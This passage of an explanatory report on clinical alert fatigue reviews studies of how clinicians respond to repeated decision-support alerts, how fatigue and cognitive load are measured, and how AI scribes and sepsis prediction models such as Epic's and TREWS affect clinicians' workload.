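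The researchers tested separately for desensitisation by tracking 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the health centres launched during the study. If clinicians became desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, a flu vaccine prompt for patients over 65. The researchers attribute that decline to the season, because patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and acceptance of the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

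That is a weak test, because six reminders are very few and a typical clinician in the study already received more than 4,000 a year. Clinicians may well have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived, in which case there would be no early peak to find.

### Alerts that wear off

Doctors did respond less over time to an alert that asked them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed the responses of 178 doctors for 36 weeks. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 35% at the end. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell further, from about 33% to 9%.

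Ancker and colleagues describe the decline in responses as 2.7% per week, but Health Data Management and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* both give 2.7% every two weeks. Starting from 50%, a relative fall of 2.7% every two weeks leaves about 31% after 36 weeks, which is close to the reported figure, whereas the same fall every week would leave about 19%.

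Repetition probably didn't cause this decline. Fierce Healthcare reported 907 alerts in total, about five per doctor, or one every seven weeks. Few people would grow numb to alerts that rare, though some doctors may have received many more than average. The doctors may instead have lost interest in the trial, or already approached the patients they thought suitable, which would also help explain why referrals fell faster than responses. The study chose at random which doctors would receive alerts, but these 178 all received them, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of time.

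Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) examined a far more repetitive alert in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*. A hospital campus in Singapore introduced it in March 2017 to warn doctors when a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's chart, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it in. By the end of 2018 the alert had fired 66,049 times for 1,874 patients, or about 35 times per patient, and doctors had dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the 60th time. They dismissed 13% of the alerts in under a second, too little time to read them.

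The study gives each doctor a score for habit strength, which starts at 0 and can approach 1. After each alert, the score changes as follows:

new H = H + α(a − H)

H is the doctor's current habit strength, a is 1 if she dismissed the alert and 0 if she didn't, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.40. In an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between doctors, a one-standard-deviation rise in habit strength went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

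This fits the habit explanation, but habit strength here is a running average of past dismissals, so it will predict the next dismissal whenever the reason for the earlier ones persists. If a patient needs the catheter and the doctor never enters a reason, she will dismiss the alert every time she opens the chart, and be right each time that the catheter should stay. Doctors may also dismiss the alert faster because they recognise it at a glance. Only doctors who kept receiving the alert reached a 60th exposure, so the drop in response time is measured partly across different groups of doctors.

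Ancker and colleagues found the same persistence in responses to repeated reminders. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. Habit would produce this difference, but so would a reason for overriding that had not changed since the last visit.

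### Overload now or exposure over months

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues measured crowding within a visit and exposure over several months in the same doctors (*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, 2022). The alert they studied, which did not block the screen, appeared at UCLA Health, a university health system in Los Angeles, when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 doctors between September 2017 and February 2021. The researchers counted a doctor as responding if she chose any of the options in the alert, such as adding a diagnosis or recording that treatment had begun.

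For each visit, the team counted the other reminders that appeared alongside the depression alert and all the reminders the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days, excluding drug alerts from both counts. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, they estimated that doctors responded to 35% of depression alerts when there were no other reminders and 30% when there were three or more. Recent exposure made a much bigger difference. Doctors who had seen fewer than 125 reminders in 90 days responded to 39% of depression alerts, while those who had seen more than 720 responded to 20%.

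The relationship between recent reminders and response rate was nonlinear, and doctors with 125 to 333 recent reminders responded slightly more often than those with the fewest. Competing reminders made a clear difference only for doctors in the middle half of recent exposure. Murad and colleagues suggest that doctors who see few reminders have attention to spare, while those who see the most are already responding so little that a few more make no difference.

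This is better evidence than the New York averages, because the result held when the team controlled for every lasting difference between doctors. For the first 16 months, until January 2019, doctors responded to 50% to 60% of depression alerts each month, with little change. In June 2019 the average number of competing reminders per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then fell gradually over many months. If crowding within the visit alone explained the decline, responses should have dropped at once, and if doctors were simply growing used to the depression alert, responses should have been falling during the first 16 months. A slow build-up of reminders of every kind fits the timing better than either explanation.

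That is a kind of desensitisation to reminders in general rather than to a single reminder over time. It would also explain why Ancker and colleagues found no clear decline in responses to individual new reminders.

An exposure count above 720 may partly reflect a heavy workload, because doctors who see more patients also see more reminders. The analysis also didn't adjust for the date. Exposure rose as the depression alert got older, and the pandemic began before the study ended, so some of the apparent effect of the 90-day count may be due to these other changes.

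A doctor who didn't respond to an alert may still have been treating the patient's depression. Psychiatrists responded to only about 8% of the alerts, compared with 35% for specialists in internal medicine. The psychiatrists were probably already treating the depression and had no use for the buttons. Doctors also responded more often when the patient's depression score was higher, which suggests that many were still reading the alerts.

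Few other studies could settle whether overload or repetition is the cause. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 papers on hospital clinicians. Only five reported results from more than one period after launch, and none of those had set out to study change over time. The team excluded another 196 papers because they did not report how long the system had been running. Only 13 of the 67 dealt purely with AI-based systems, and the alerts discussed in this section all come from older kinds of software, so it is largely unknown whether doctors' responses to AI alerts decline in the same way.

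### What junior doctors describe

Logs record what clinicians click, but not what they notice or think. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* is based on interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals in 2024 and 2025. None of the doctors said that every alert fatigued them, or that no alert did. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue lies on a continuum and varies with the alert, the task and the time of day.

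Some doctors failed to notice alerts at all. One called alerts "part of the furniture" and described looking past a warning that a prescription was about to expire. Doctors mostly missed alerts that did not block the screen, but they sometimes missed pop-ups too. Others noticed an alert but took in only its title, colour or layout before cancelling it. Many of them were confident that they could recognise alerts this way and did not feel fatigued by them, although alerts that look alike are easy to confuse. The doctors who consistently felt fatigued were those who tried to work out what a wordy or ambiguous alert meant and what to do about it.

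The effort of interpreting alerts gradually led some doctors to give up and click through them quickly. Overload may therefore come first and lead to a habit, which could continue after the busy period ends. The slow decline at UCLA after the number of competing reminders doubled is consistent with that sequence but doesn't prove it.

Some of the doctors had broken the pattern for a while, for example after changing jobs or making a mistake. One said that complacency returned when nothing had gone wrong for a long time.

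The interviews also revealed causes that alert logs don't record. Doctors received pager messages, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages alongside alerts, and several said time pressure made their fatigue worse. One said it came "in waves" when tasks had piled up. A study that counts only alerts per visit, or only visits per year, will miss most of this. Junior doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it, which can happen without overload or long exposure. The doctors saw the number of alerts as a problem only when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once.

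Interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers interviewed only junior doctors in cities, who volunteered or were reached through colleagues, and did not compare their accounts with logs of what they had clicked. People are also bad at reporting their own inattention. A doctor can report an alert she skimmed, but not one she never noticed, unless she discovers it later.

### Fewer alerts or different ones

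A hospital that misjudges the cause may choose a remedy that does nothing. If doctors are overloaded, making an important alert brighter or larger won't give them any more attention, and it may draw some away from other tasks. If doctors have become desensitised to one particular alert, removing the others may not make them notice it again, and the hospital should change or retire it. A new design might not work for long, either. One of the Australian doctors said that after 20 appearances in a day, people stop noticing an alert whether it is in "red or rainbow or purple".

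Murad and colleagues suggest withholding low-priority reminders when they would compete with more important ones. Their results imply that this might do little for the doctors with the heaviest exposure, who rarely responded to the depression alert even when no other reminders competed with it. For those doctors, the hospital would probably have to cut the total number of reminders and keep it low for months before response rates improved much.

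Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if clinicians pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the rate among pharmacists fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without changing their behaviour.

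Cutting repeats makes sense under all three explanations, because clinicians would see fewer alerts in each visit, meet the same signal less often and get less practice at dismissing it. Ancker and colleagues recommend it. In their study, after clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they accepted only about 1 in 1,000 of its repeats for the same patient. For reminders, they accepted about 120 in 1,000. Silencing a drug alert once a clinician has overridden it would therefore lose very few responses, unless the patient's condition had changed in the meantime. Silencing reminders in the same way would lose many more, perhaps because a patient who had no time for a vaccine at one visit may agree to it at the next.

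## How are alert fatigue and cognitive load measured?

Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether clinicians are less fatigued after a hospital silences half its alerts. They have counted millions of alerts and clicks but have rarely stated what result would show alert fatigue.

### What researchers count

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for researchers' working definitions of alert fatigue in systematic reviews, assuming that any systematic review of the subject would define it. Only one did, so they widened the search to reviews with any figure on how many alerts fired, how accurate they were or how clinicians responded, and ended up with 22.

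Twelve of the 22 reviews reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate, ten the acceptance rate and seven the positive predictive value. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, the figure a hospital most needs to judge whether ignoring alerts is causing harm. The team did not check how much the reviews relied on the same studies, so these counts indicate what reviewers look for rather than what hospitals collect.

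Kane-Gill, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) wrote the one review with a working definition of alert fatigue, *Technologic Distractions (Part 1)*, a guide for intensive care staff that drew on 26 articles. They expected few studies to measure desensitisation directly, so they accepted a fall in the number of alerts as a proxy for a fall in fatigue. By this measure, a hospital that switched off 500 of its 1,000 daily alerts would halve its alert fatigue, even if clinicians kept clicking through the other 500 without reading them.

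Ray and colleagues suggest a rough check for alert fatigue that needs only override rates. Doctors who have stopped reading alerts should dismiss every type at a similar rate, so widely differing rates may point to another problem. The rates differed widely in Nanji's outpatient study. Doctors overrode interaction alerts less often than some other types, yet reviewers thought most of the interaction overrides were wrong. Perhaps the doctors had underestimated how much interactions matter, in which case showing severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

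However, this check can easily mislead. Some doctors in the Australian interviews recognised alerts by title or colour and cancelled them unread. Doctors who do this will dismiss some types far more than others, and they may still miss an important renal alert.

### Two proposed definitions

Kane-Gill and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure for future studies. As Ray and colleagues describe it, researchers would measure the rate of inappropriate overrides per alert and call the result alert fatigue only if clinicians also showed high cognitive load or desensitisation. Researchers could measure cognitive load with existing workload questionnaires.

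The extra condition excludes some ordinary mistakes, such as when a rested doctor reads a warning carefully but misjudges the risk. It also excludes a doctor who ignores alerts because she distrusts them, although Ray and colleagues list distrust among the likely causes of alert fatigue. A shortage of nurses may also raise a ward's cognitive load, in which case wrong overrides and high load would occur together without the alerts having caused either.

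Ray and colleagues prefer to measure alert fatigue as a change over time. A hospital would first measure the baseline rate at which clinicians respond appropriately to alerts. Alert fatigue would be a statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline that remained after researchers controlled for other influences on engagement. The size of the fall would indicate its severity.

The proposal assumes that alerts overload, desensitise or disillusion clinicians only after building up over time, whereas a very busy month is temporary. The controls matter because response rates also fall for reasons other than alert fatigue, as they probably did for the flu vaccine reminder in New York.

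Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical and say it needs testing. Researchers could check, for example, whether the falls are earlier or larger where alerts are numerous or irrelevant. The UCLA study of depression alerts is close to the design Ray and colleagues have in mind, but Murad and colleagues did not judge whether each response was appropriate.

A baseline from before fatigue set in will often be hard to find. If clinicians are already fatigued when measurement begins, as those in New York may have been, their response rate can stay low and flat for years. A hospital using this definition would then conclude that it had no alert fatigue.

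The proposal also leaves open which alerts to count. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alerts are relevant, and doctors who used to respond correctly to every alert start dismissing them all unread. Their rate of appropriate responses drops only from 100% to 99%, because dismissing the 990 irrelevant alerts was appropriate. If researchers count only the relevant alerts, the rate drops to zero. The second figure is clearly the one to use, but it requires someone to identify the relevant alerts first.

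### Two wards that override 90%

An invented example shows which measures can separate careful from careless overriding. Two wards each receive 1,000 alerts in a month and override 900. Experts review the charts and decide that doctors wrongly dismissed 20 alerts on Ward A (2% of all alerts received) and 200 on Ward B (20%). Each ward accepted the other 100 alerts, all of which were relevant.

| Measure | Ward A | Ward B |
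|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 30% |
| Alerts wrongly dismissed | 2% | 20% |
| Relevant alerts that doctors acted on | 100 of 120 (83%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |

The three measures that reviews report most often are identical on the two wards. Positive predictive value is higher on Ward B, but this difference is misleading, because a manager who assumed that inaccurate alerts cause fatigue would send help to Ward A.

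Only the measures in the last two rows show that Ward B has the problem, and both depend on chart review. The review can be small because the gap between the wards is so wide. In a random sample of 100 overrides from each ward, experts would expect to find about two wrong overrides on Ward A and 22 on Ward B.

Smaller changes take far more work to detect. If the share of wrongly dismissed alerts on Ward A doubled from 2% to 4%, reviewers would need to judge about 1,140 alerts from before the change and 1,140 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to agree with each other much better than reviewers did in Seoul. Few hospitals will pay for such a review every year, which may be why they settle for override rates that a computer can count for free.

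Even a perfect chart review would not settle whether Ward B has alert fatigue, because Kane-Gill's and Ray's definitions require different evidence. If the ward's doctors have wrongly dismissed 20% of alerts since records began and report a very high workload, they meet Kane-Gill's definition but not Ray's, because their responses to alerts have not worsened. If instead the share wrongly dismissed rose from 5% to 20% over a year, other causes have been ruled out, and workload ratings stayed low, the ward meets Ray's definition. It would then meet Kane-Gill's only if someone could show desensitisation, which is much harder to measure than workload.

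### Asking clinicians about fatigue

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* makes a more basic objection to all these measures, that alert fatigue is a subjective mental state and clicks and response times measure it only indirectly. For example, some of the study's junior doctors dismissed an alert quickly but still found it useful, because it prompted a moment's thought and took little effort. The researchers recommend that future studies ask clinicians about their fatigue as well as measuring what they do.

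The Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire is a tested measure of fatigue from bedside alarms. Wunderlich, Amende-Wolf and colleagues developed it because they could find no standard way to measure alarm fatigue (*A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians*, 2023). Its nine items cover two themes: the mental and physical effects of alarms, and how staff cope with them.

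*Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire* tested the questionnaire on 265 and then 1,212 intensive care staff in Germany. Answers grouped into the two expected themes. Scores correlated moderately with people's own estimates of their alarm fatigue (0.45 and 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with how many false alarms they thought they heard, which is another reason not to treat the number of alerts as a measure of fatigue. But both checks compare one self-report with another, so they don't show whether staff with high scores miss more alarms. The questionnaire would also need new testing before it could be used for decision-support alerts.

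### Measuring cognitive load

Researchers infer cognitive load from what people report, how well they manage a second task, how their bodies react or what they do at the computer, because they cannot observe it directly.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Use during real care |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | Changes from moment to moment | Practical after a task, but takes clinicians' time |
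| Secondary task | Attention left over from the main task | Which part of the work used up the rest | Rarely acceptable, because it adds work |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looks and for how long | Whether she took in what she saw | Possible, with equipment and safeguards for patients' privacy |
| Heart, skin and brain signals | Bodily reactions as they happen | Whether load, stress or movement caused them | Wearable sensors are practical; scalp electrodes seldom are |
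| Activity logs | Clicks, keystrokes and time on each screen | Thinking, silent reading and interruptions away from the screen | Easy, with no effort from the clinician |

In a secondary-task experiment, a doctor might prescribe for a simulated patient while pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If she responds more slowly or misses the light when alerts appear, the alerts have left her less attention to spare. Hospitals need to know how much clinicians can review, and this method comes closer than the others to measuring that. It works only if she keeps prioritizing the prescribing, because a doctor who concentrates on the light will seem to have plenty of attention left.

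Brain recordings can use the same logic without requiring the person to press a button. The person hears a series of identical tones with an occasional odd one, and the brain's electrical response to the odd tone tends to shrink as the main task demands more attention.

Eye tracking could show whether a doctor looked at the text of an alert she dismissed, which alert logs don't record. It can also measure pupil size, which increases with mental effort but also changes with light. *Assessment of Visual Attention in Teams with or without Dedicated Team Leaders* combined eye tracking with a workload questionnaire, but it covered only three teams in simulated newborn care. Eye tracking is harder on a hospital ward, where the light changes, people move about and patients haven't agreed to be recorded.

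### The NASA questionnaire

Most studies ask participants to rate their own workload. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a systematic review, found that 13 of its 25 studies used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) or a version of it. NASA developed the index in the 1980s for pilots and other operators. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to flight simulations.

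The person rates six things from 0 to 100. Mental demand covers thinking, deciding and searching, physical demand covers bodily activity, and temporal demand covers time pressure. The other three are the person's own performance, effort and frustration. A high performance rating means they think they did badly.

For the full score, she also compares the scales in pairs. There are 15 possible pairs, and for each she picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5, and the score is:

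workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

The raw version of the index is quicker because it skips the comparisons and averages the six ratings. The same systematic review reports that dropping the weights reduces sensitivity only slightly. Shah, Monkman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* that studies of clinicians do not score the index consistently. Researchers also use different scales. The newborn-care teams marked theirs from 1 to 20, and Taylor, in *Tipping the Scales*, lists unstandardised scale designs and inconsistent rounding among the criticisms of the index. A score of 55 in one hospital and 45 in another may therefore reflect different forms rather than different workloads.

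In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) criticize the index's total score. Any such total is a problem because people's ratings rank demands without measuring them in equal units. Ten points of frustration need not equal ten points of physical demand, but an average treats them as equal. Shah and colleagues cite this critique and suggest that researchers may do better to report the six scales separately.

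The index also has no fatigue scale. According to NASA's manual, the developers dropped one from an earlier version because it proved irrelevant to workload. A high score can support a claim of overload, but a desensitised doctor who clicks through alerts without effort may well score low.

The timing of ratings also matters. According to the manual, people who rated a simulated task afterwards, while watching a replay, gave ratings close to those they had given at the time, but clinicians rarely get a replay. In the preprint *Burnout and Cognitive Load Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Burrola-Mendez, West and colleagues (2026) asked 68 clinicians at the University of Washington to rate the past month of clinical work as a whole. Ratings like these cover the whole job, so they can't show how much of the load came from alerts or any other part of it.

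The same survey shows why the separate scales are worth keeping. Clinicians with burnout rated their frustration about 35 points higher than the others did, time pressure 19 points higher and mental demand 15 points higher, after adjustment for factors such as age and experience. Effort, physical demand and performance did not differ significantly. Only about 15 of the 68 clinicians were free of burnout, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. A total score also combines the effort of diagnosing a patient with the effort of finding the right screen. One respondent commented that high cognitive load "can be a good thing", but shouldn't come from using the record system.

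### When the measures disagree

Shah and colleagues used several measures at once. Ten trainee and six experienced family doctors in Ottawa each held two video consultations with actors playing patients. Only one of the patients had past results in the electronic record. The doctors completed the raw NASA-TLX after each consultation. The researchers timed the doctors' computer use from recordings and looked for signs of stress.

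The trainees spent a median of 42% of the consultation on the computer when there were past results to find, against 30% when there were none. The six trainees whose gestures the researchers timed also spent more of that consultation touching their faces, hands or glasses, a behavior that earlier research links to mental strain. Yet the trainees' median workload score was lower when there were past results to find, at 46 against 54. Across all the doctors, workload scores did not correlate significantly with computer use.

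With so few doctors, chance could account for much of this. One person coded the gestures, and only for 18 of the 32 consultations, because the work was slow. Still, the recordings contained lapses that no workload score would reveal. One trainee asked a patient whether she was married after she had mentioned her spouse several times. People can miss information while attending to a screen and still not rate the task as especially demanding.

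### From writing to checking

These weaknesses matter more when software writes the notes. Xie and colleagues argue that the relevant question is whether the software saves more time in drafting than it adds in checking, correcting, recording where the text came from and dealing with exceptions. A single workload score is poorly suited to measuring that difference.

In the invented example below, a doctor rates the work of writing a note herself and then of checking one that an AI scribe drafted. For simplicity, the example gives the scales the same weights for both tasks, although according to NASA's manual, raters should set new weights whenever the task is distinctly different.

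| Scale | Weight | Writing a note | Checking a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 60 | 80 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 60 |
| Performance (high is poor) | 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Frustration | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| **Raw score** | | **50** | **50** |
| **Weighted score** | | **58** | **63** |

With the scribe, the doctor types less and feels less rushed, but she has to think harder to compare the draft with her memory and is less sure that she did it well. These changes cancel out in the raw score, which stays the same. The weighted score rises by about five points, which a hospital could easily attribute to chance. Neither total shows that mental demand rose by 20 points, the change most likely to exhaust her capacity to review.

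The questionnaire also doesn't measure how long the work lasts. If checking the AI scribe's note takes a clinician three minutes and writing one takes eight, the scribe may make her day easier even though checking requires harder thinking. But if she uses the saved time to see more patients, she may spend the whole afternoon on the more demanding task.

Activity logs can supply the times, but they tend to undercount checking. Shah and colleagues used a record-system vendor's rule that stops counting active use when the next five seconds contain no keystroke or mouse movement. A doctor who types steadily for eight minutes logs eight minutes of work. If she instead reads a scribe's draft for three minutes, scrolling once every 20 seconds, her nine scrolls would log at most 45 seconds, counting the full five seconds after each. Her logged time on the note would fall by more than 90%, while her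 actual time would fall by about 60%.

The opposite error occurs when a doctor signs the draft without reading it. Her log would be nearly as short as a colleague's who read every line, and the hospital might judge them equally efficient. To tell them apart, it could plant known mistakes in simulated drafts and count how many each doctor catches, or have someone compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations.

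## Do AI alerts lighten the load or add to it?

A deterioration score could save a ward doctor work if it reliably spotted patients who were getting worse, because she could worry less about the patients it didn't flag. But if she still has to watch everyone herself, the alerts add to her work. Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so hospitals have good reason to want early warnings.

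### From a score to an alert

A drug-interaction rule runs when a doctor places an order, but a predictive model runs all the time. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the US medical-records company Epic Systems, recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it can trigger an alert.

The table shows an invented model that scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Checking a flagged patient takes five minutes.

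| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | Time to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 2.5 hours |
| 30 | 120 | 30 | 20 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 300 | 45 | 5 | 25 hours |

As the threshold drops, each extra case takes more flags to find. Lowering it from 60 to 30 adds 90 flags and catches 15 more cases, or six flags per extra case. Lowering it again to 10 also catches 15 more cases, but takes 12 flags for each.

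The lowest threshold is safest if staff can check every flag, but when time is short it can lead them to find fewer cases. Suppose they have time for only 150 checks. At a threshold of 30, they can check all 120 flagged patients and find 30 cases. At a threshold of 10, they can check only half of the 300 flagged patients, and will find about 22 cases if they choose at random. Staff could avoid this by starting with the highest scores, but only if the software displays the scores and they don't have to answer alerts in the order they arrive.

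Even a model with a low false-alert rate per score can have a high rate per stay, because it scores each patient many times. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* replayed the records of 17,441 past hospital stays through a model as if they were happening live. Those stays totaled 2,387,482 patient-hours, or about 137 hours each. If a model scored a healthy patient every hour for 137 hours, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert on each score and each score independent, the patient would have a 13% chance of at least one false alert. Scoring every 15 minutes would raise that to 42%. The true figures would be lower because a real patient's readings change little from one hour to the next.

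In that replay, the model flagged 3,532 patients, of whom 388 (11%) had sepsis at some point. Only 182 developed it within 24 hours of the first alert. A doctor who examined one of the others on the day of the alert might reasonably have found nothing wrong and moved on, even if the patient fell ill later that week.

Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's alert thresholds. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. At Michigan's threshold, Emory would have caught more cases but also sent its staff many more false alerts.

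### More accurate, but more alerts

A hospital can buy a more accurate model and still end up with more alerts if the model covers more patients. For example, an old rule might cover a single ward of 200 patients and flag 20% of them, or 40 people. If the hospital replaced it with a better model that flagged only 8% of patients but covered all 1,000 in the building, the total would double to 80. Doctors on the original ward would get 16 alerts instead of 40, while their colleagues elsewhere would get 64 instead of none. If the hospital forgot to switch off the old rule, the original ward could get as many as 56.

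Each hospital therefore has to consider whether a new system will replace an old one. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, one hospital that introduced a machine-learning sepsis system had previously used a pop-up rule based on signs of inflammation and failing organs. In a perspective article, *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals more often add AI tools to existing work than replace any of it, and that tools from different vendors produce overlapping alerts. Arithmetic supports the point about overlap. If six models each independently flag 5% of patients, about 26% of patients will have at least one flag, even though the hospital may have judged 5% acceptable each time it approved a model.

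The number of alerts can also rise when the alert threshold stays the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, using the same threshold throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day. Between the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 patient and the third week after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

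The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been about patients who were dangerously ill. Those alerts would have been no easier to handle, because staff had less time just when the software was flagging more patients. An alert threshold that gives a ward a manageable number of alerts in an ordinary month may be far too low in an epidemic.

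### Epic's first sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

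It therefore caught 843 cases, about one for every eight patients it flagged. Doctors had already given all but 183 of those 843 patients timely antibiotics, so there were about 38 flagged stays (6,971 divided by 183) for every patient whose treatment an alert might have hastened.

The researchers also calculated a standard measure called the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level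 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for results elsewhere.

In a later University of Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment for sepsis (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model's first version included antibiotics among its predictors, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score herself. The resulting alert would be correct and would count in the model's favour, but she would have to deal with a message about a patient she was already treating.

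A doctor may dismiss a correct sepsis alert because she ordered antibiotics an hour earlier. A chart reviewer who sees only that the patient had sepsis and that the doctor dismissed the alert might suspect alert fatigue.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Doctors responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system in five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland. It screened 469,419 hospital visits between April 2018 and March 2020. Its predictors did not include antibiotics. The table compares it with the Michigan results. The last row is the number of patients flagged for each flagged patient who had sepsis.

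| | Epic's first model, Michigan | TREWS, Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Visits or stays with sepsis | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Visits or stays flagged | 18% | 6.7% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 67% | 18% |
| Patients flagged per case caught | 8.3 | 3.9 |

TREWS missed fewer sepsis cases and sent fewer alerts, even though sepsis was rarer among the patients it screened, which normally makes false alerts more common. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different kinds of patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but those differences would need to have a large effect to reverse it.

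Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the patients TREWS flagged, and for 73% within three hours. These figures are not directly comparable with the 90% override rates common for drug alerts. An evaluation meant opening the alert and recording whether the patient had sepsis, so a doctor who examined a patient and recorded no sepsis counted as having responded. With a drug alert, the same decision would be recorded as an override. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the patients they evaluated, so by the usual drug-alert measure they accepted about a third of all the alerts.

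The TREWS measure is still the better one because it separates a deliberate "no" from no answer, but it can't show how carefully clinicians considered the question. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 patients, but only 5,388 of them met the researchers' criteria when the researchers examined the records afterwards. Those criteria may have missed some real cases. Clinicians may also have accepted false alerts, which would be automation bias. The study did not measure unnecessary antibiotics, so it can't show how often clinicians accepted false alerts.

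Clinicians also failed to confirm sepsis in 29% of the patients who had it and whose alerts they evaluated. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the usual symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. A second opinion should be most useful for these patients. Clinicians also dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and overnight. The researchers suggest that heavier workloads late in the day may explain this, but they did not measure workload directly.

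Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, as the overload explanation predicts. But those who had recently evaluated a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, which would be unexpected if repetition alone wore clinicians down. However, clinicians who like a tool will keep responding to its alerts, so this result may reflect their existing attitudes rather than an effect of practice.

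Patients appeared to benefit when clinicians responded quickly to TREWS alerts. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or never evaluated it. Deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. But nobody assigned alerts to patients at random. Freethink points out that responses may have been late because a team was small or overwhelmed, and that such a team might have had worse results with or without TREWS. The researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, but a record system contains little about how overworked a team was at a given time.

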